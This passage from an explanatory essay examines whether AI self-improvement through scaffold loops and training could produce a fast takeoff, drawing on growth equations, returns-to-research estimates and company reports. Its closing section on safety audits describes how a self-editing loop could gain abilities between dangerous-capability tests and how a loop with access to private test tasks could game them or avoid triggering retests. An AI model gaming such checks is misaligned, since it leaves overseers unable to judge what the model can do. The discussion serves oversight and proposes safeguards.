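If the factor is below 1, self-improvement levels off. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so w units of work might yield a gain of only log(w). If w is 100, the gain is 4.61. Adding that to the original 100 units gives a gain of log(104.61), or 4.65, and reinvesting this new gain in the same way still gives 4.65 after rounding.

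If the factor is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, but if it is far above 1, the first AI to get a sustained return on improving itself outpaces everyone else.

Yudkowsky had two main reasons to take the last case seriously. First, evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each step towards human intelligence. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (A footnote calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".) Second, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, an AI could rewrite its own algorithms, but people can't use their progress to redesign their brains. Economic history therefore lacks an important part of the feedback loop.

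Such an AI could first make gains from its software and existing computers, and by the time those gains ran out, it might be clever enough to get past the next obstacle.

### The case for gradual progress

Yudkowsky attributed the middle case roughly to Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, no single AI matters much compared with an economy of billions of people, so most improvements to any AI come from outside it. Gradual change could still be fast, since Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double once every month to once every year.

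Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it, and that this earlier AI will already be useful enough to speed up research. He therefore expected a complete four-year period in which world output doubled before the first one-year period in which it did. He still expected AI to transform the economy, but with visible acceleration beforehand.

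Each of these works suggests what to expect from scaffold loops, though none makes a prediction about them. If the return on reinvestment has to pass a threshold, a weak system should improve briefly and stop, which is what most loops do. If progress depends on many small insights from many people, the useful edits should be ordinary and the largest jumps should come from outside the loop, such as from a new model. This also fits the evidence. If mediocre versions come first, loops should be modestly useful now and improve with each generation of models. The evidence for this is mixed, because studies disagree about whether stronger models write better scaffolds.

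The record fits all three views, so it does little to help us choose between them. It is better evidence about the narrower claim that a system's progress will accelerate just because it can edit its own software.

### When growth accelerates

Economists who model this question usually start from an equation for the growth of ideas. Let A be the level of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

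dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

where δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent λ measures how well simultaneous effort adds up. If λ is below 1, ten researchers working at once achieve less than ten times as much as one.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = cA for some constant c. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

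(1/A) · dA/dt = δc^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller, even though AI is still doing all the research. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research, and the threshold between acceleration and slowdown is r = 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025) describe r more concretely in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12 and 8 days. The case where r is 0.7 counts as a fizzle, but software would still improve about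 30-fold in the first year.

The ρ of a scaffold loop can't be converted into r, because benchmark points aren't units of A and because steady percentage growth in A already makes each absolute gain larger than the last.

Researchers have estimated r from the history of several kinds of software:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
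| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, except for one end of the US economy range, which comes from earlier work by economists. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* places most weight on chess, which has by far the best data. For most of the other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't rule out a value above 1.

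Chess is also the closest match to a scaffold loop, except that humans propose the changes. Volunteers submit changes to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and a testing system plays games to see whether each change makes the program stronger. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of these tests. The loop has run for years, and its returns are close to the threshold but probably below it.

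Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They reach the upper part of this range partly by doubling r to include improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds. They cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements were worth as much as a threefold yearly increase in training compute, about the same as the gain from better training algorithms.

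The scaffold experiments give a reason to make this adjustment smaller, because it assumes that scaffold and model progress multiply year after year. But a new model can make an old scaffold's corrections unnecessary, and a scaffold tuned to one model can make another perform worse. Scaffold gains that have to be found again after each release don't add to long-run growth the way a better training algorithm does.

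### The compute that experiments need

The equation R = cA treats research as needing only thinking. AI researchers also need computers for experiments, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of machines might spend most of their time waiting.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce compute, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computers from 2014 to 2024. With research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. The paper also measures compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the leading models, which accounts for experiments needing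 more compute as models grow. On this measure σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training.

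Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a similar adjustment for OpenAI. In natural log units per year, software efficiency grew at about 1.1, research compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, so total research input grew at about 1.15. Dividing software growth by input growth gives an r of roughly 0.96. If compute then stopped growing, only cognitive labor, which has the remaining third of the weight, could increase. That would reduce r to about 0.32. The same adjustment also brings all their other central estimates below 1.

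Compute limits could still allow a period of very fast software progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) applies the kind of formula sceptics use, in which thinking and compute are complements. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster before compute prevented any further speed-up.

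*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that more copies of an AI are as good as a better one. Taken literally, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do remain a bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks.

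The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have wide ranges that include failure. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so these figures don't resolve the objection above.

On this account, many scaffold gains are of the less useful kind, because they let an agent solve more tasks by making more model calls, which raises capability but may lower efficiency. Some evolved scaffolds, though, use less text than the ones they replace, and a good scaffold sometimes lets a small model perform as well as a larger one.

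Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers short of compute could turn to scaffolding and prompting, because experiments on them need little compute. They need little compared with training a model, but compute is still the bottleneck inside the loop, because testing an edit that took minutes to write uses most of the budget.

Testing also gets more expensive as the gains shrink. Suppose two scaffolds each solve about half of their tasks, and the loop wants to be fairly confident of a real difference d between them. If it requires a gap of two standard errors, each scaffold needs about

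n = 2/d²

rollouts. A gain of ten points takes 200 rollouts per scaffold, a gain of five takes 800, and a gain of one takes 20,000. Comparing results task by task can reduce these numbers, but halving the gain still means roughly four times as many rollouts. A cleverer proposer doesn't change this, except by finding larger improvements or by judging edits well enough to skip some of the tests.

### The chain a scaffold loop would need

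For a frozen model to take off through its scaffold, a better scaffold has to make the model a better proposer, and the better proposer has to find a larger improvement next time. Let a be the increase in the proposer's skill for each point the scaffold gains, and b the increase in the next gain for each unit of skill. The slope k, which measures how much each point of ability adds to the next gain, is then

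k = a · b

If either a or b is zero, the chain is broken, however large the other is. The evidence for each link is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The loop finds a better scaffold | Good, though gains on new benchmarks are usually small |
| The better scaffold makes the same model a better proposer | Some, mainly from hyperagents, whose first improver barely worked |
| A better proposer finds larger gains | Mixed, because the two main comparisons of proposers disagree |
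| Each gain is larger than the last over many rounds | None so far |

The second link distinguishes a frozen loop from ordinary engineering, and it has been tested the least. In most systems, the proposer never works inside the scaffold it edits, so *a* is zero by design. These systems aren't recursive, so a flat curve from one of them isn't evidence about recursion.

Even with every link in place, k has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. One of the proposer studies implied a k of about 0.08, so a drop of about 7% in the value of the remaining edits would cancel the benefit of a better proposer. In the longest well-documented run, gains fell by roughly a third per round. Both figures are rough and come from different tasks, but the gap between them is large.

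Running many copies of the proposer wouldn't necessarily help. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved that picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best agent's limit sooner but doesn't raise that limit. A majority vote can do better than any one agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Their 30 agents came from one model family and tended to fail on the same tasks, with a majority failing on 23 of 55. Agents from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

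### Loops that reach training

Other loops use AI to improve how models are trained. Their gains can end up in the weights of the next model, so these loops aren't limited to what a frozen model can do.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works much like the scaffold loops. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests them, and the best versions go back into the pool. One of its targets was code that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve made this code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Whitfill and Wu cite the result as an early example of AI speeding up AI research.

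This loop is closed, since Gemini helped shorten the next Gemini's training, but it is weak and slow. Halving the training time would take 69 separate improvements of 1%, and the model that proposes improvements benefits from each one only after another training run.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a smaller example called autoresearch in March 2026. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. Over about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent found the changes on a smaller model, and they also worked on a larger one. But the model that improved was far too weak to do research,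 and the agent that proposed the changes stayed the same. For the improvement to be recursive, the loop would have to run at a company that trains its own coding agents.

The leading companies do this, and in 2026 they began to publish figures. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier internal test in which Claude chose the next step at a difficult point in a research project. Its choice was at least as good as a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

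The work people still do limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take over half the work. Consistent with this, Anthropic's August risk report considered the company's research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The remaining work can also become the new bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that this had already happened with human code review at Anthropic.

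Google DeepMind's accounts are harder to reconcile. In October, the lab found no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI's help grew between the two accounts, or if it improved the models without increasing their rate of improvement. The October finding rests on measurements and deserves more weight until the lab publishes newer ones.

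In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it gets any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On OpenAI's measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

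AI research assistance is one possible cause of the sudden change of slope. gw (2026) offers another in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat". It explains the change of slope well, but if it is right, the fast phase will end when the backlog runs out, so the next year of data should help to test it.

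Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, judging by a combined index of benchmarks. The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and before coding agents were much use. Each company has had one such speedup, and if large-scale reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's, it may also explain Anthropic's a year later.

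Pretraining loss also leaves out a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that the measure doesn't include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

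The measure also leaves out scaffolds, so it can't show how much they contributed. They probably contributed something, since the agents that write the companies' code are models inside scaffolds. But the companies' figures combine better models, better scaffolds, more computers and the work of thousands of people. This combined loop could accelerate even if scaffold gains don't compound, and it could keep improving after a frozen loop plateaus.

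### The record as evidence against fast takeoff

The scaffold experiments can be read as fairly direct evidence against the fast-takeoff argument. Anyone with access to a model can start one of these loops, and dozens of teams have. If an AI that edits its own software tended to set off a chain of growing improvements, some of those teams should have seen one begin. Instead, their loops produced better file tools, checks before submission and rules against repeating a failed command, and the gains mostly dwindled.

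The best argument that past plateaus don't rule out a fast takeoff is an analogy with Fermi's reactor in Chicago. His team pulled out the last control rod in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then flattened out, until one more pull of twelve inches made it keep rising. Each earlier plateau correctly showed that the reactor was below the threshold, but not that the threshold was out of reach. Present loops may likewise have a ρ below 1 because their models are still poor at research, and a better model could raise ρ to 1 or above even if every earlier run had leveled off.

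But the plateaus in Chicago got much higher as the threshold approached, which is how physicists can predict it. If each gain is a constant fraction ρ of the one before, the total gain is twice the first gain when ρ is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9, and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Researchers could look for the same pattern by running one loop with each new generation of models and comparing the total gain with the first. In the travel-planning experiments, this ratio was 2.8 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.2 for the larger one, so it did not rise with model size. Two models, with runs of different lengths, are far too few to establish a trend, and nobody has yet published such a comparison for leading models.

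### The record as a test too small to count

The other reading is that these experiments were never a fair test of fast takeoff. Frozen weights limit how much the system can improve, and a score capped at 100% has to level off whatever the improver does. Most runs last hours or days, many use small executors, and few use the strongest available model as both improver and executor. On this reading, the concern is AI that does research on its own training, and a small model that stops improving at travel planning is weak evidence about that.

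A frozen loop can show more about speed than this argument allows, though much of the argument is right. In a reactor, most neutrons appear immediately, but about 0.6% come later from the decay of fission products. The Chicago reactor had a multiplication factor of 1.0006 with these delayed neutrons and 0.9946 without them, so the reaction needed them to keep growing. Its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006.

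Scaffold edits take effect in the next round, while improvements to training have to wait for a new model. If scaffold edits can't sustain growth alone, progress may still accelerate through training, but each turn of the loop would take as long as a training run and the tests that follow it. That would make a takeoff within days much less likely, but would have less effect on the likelihood of one that takes a year or two.

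The waiting time isn't fixed, however. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could progressively shorten experiments and training runs. Small weight updates already take far less time than training a model from scratch, and in some experiments such updates restarted progress after a scaffold search had stalled. The loop with frozen weights therefore gives some evidence against the fastest takeoff scenarios, but only as long as major improvements still depend on long training runs.

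### Audits that watch only the weights

AI companies' own safety frameworks also treat training as the main reason to retest a system. They require tests for dangerous abilities, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the testers already use good scaffolds. But although a finished training run or a large increase in effective compute usually triggers a new assessment, a rewritten scaffold may not. A system could therefore gain abilities between assessments without any change to its weights.

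A one-time gain is enough to cross a safety threshold, even if gains don't compound, and some scaffolds have produced large one-time gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold, for example, roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a set of software bugs, although similar tasks had guided the search. A company that had tested the model for a comparable ability only in the original scaffold would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

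Proposals to slow AI development have the same gap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. The same incentive would apply to scaffolds, which are cheaper to change and don't affect pretraining loss.

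Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors monitor whether a scaffold is expanding itself, for example by writing new tools and keeping them for later use. They accept that this would produce false alarms, since a scaffold can keep growing while its gains shrink. Developers also change scaffolds too often for a full assessment after every edit. A less demanding rule would be to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities whenever a new scaffold raises scores on a fixed set of private tasks by more than the measurement error. The loop must have no access to those tasks or their scores, because it could otherwise learn to do well on them or to avoid triggering the repeat tests.
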